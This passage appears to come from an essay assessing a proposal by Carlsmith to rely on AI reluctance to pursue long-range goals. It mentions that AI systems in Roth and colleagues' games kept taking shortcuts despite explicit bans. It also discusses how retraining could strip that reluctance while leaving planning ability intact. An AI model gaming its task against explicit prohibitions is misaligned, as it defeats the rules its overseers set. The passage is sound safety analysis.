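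That seems reasonable for systems whose failures people can notice and survive, but current reliability is a modest standard, since explicit bans didn't fully stop the shortcuts in Roth and colleagues' games. Carlsmith's proposal also doesn't confine ability, because an AI that can pursue a ten-year target on request must be able to plan for a great many outcomes. Anyone able to retrain it could weaken its reluctance and leave its planning ability intact. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on that reluctance in AIs that are smarter than people and have motives nobody understands, and he wants earlier systems to help find an alternative.
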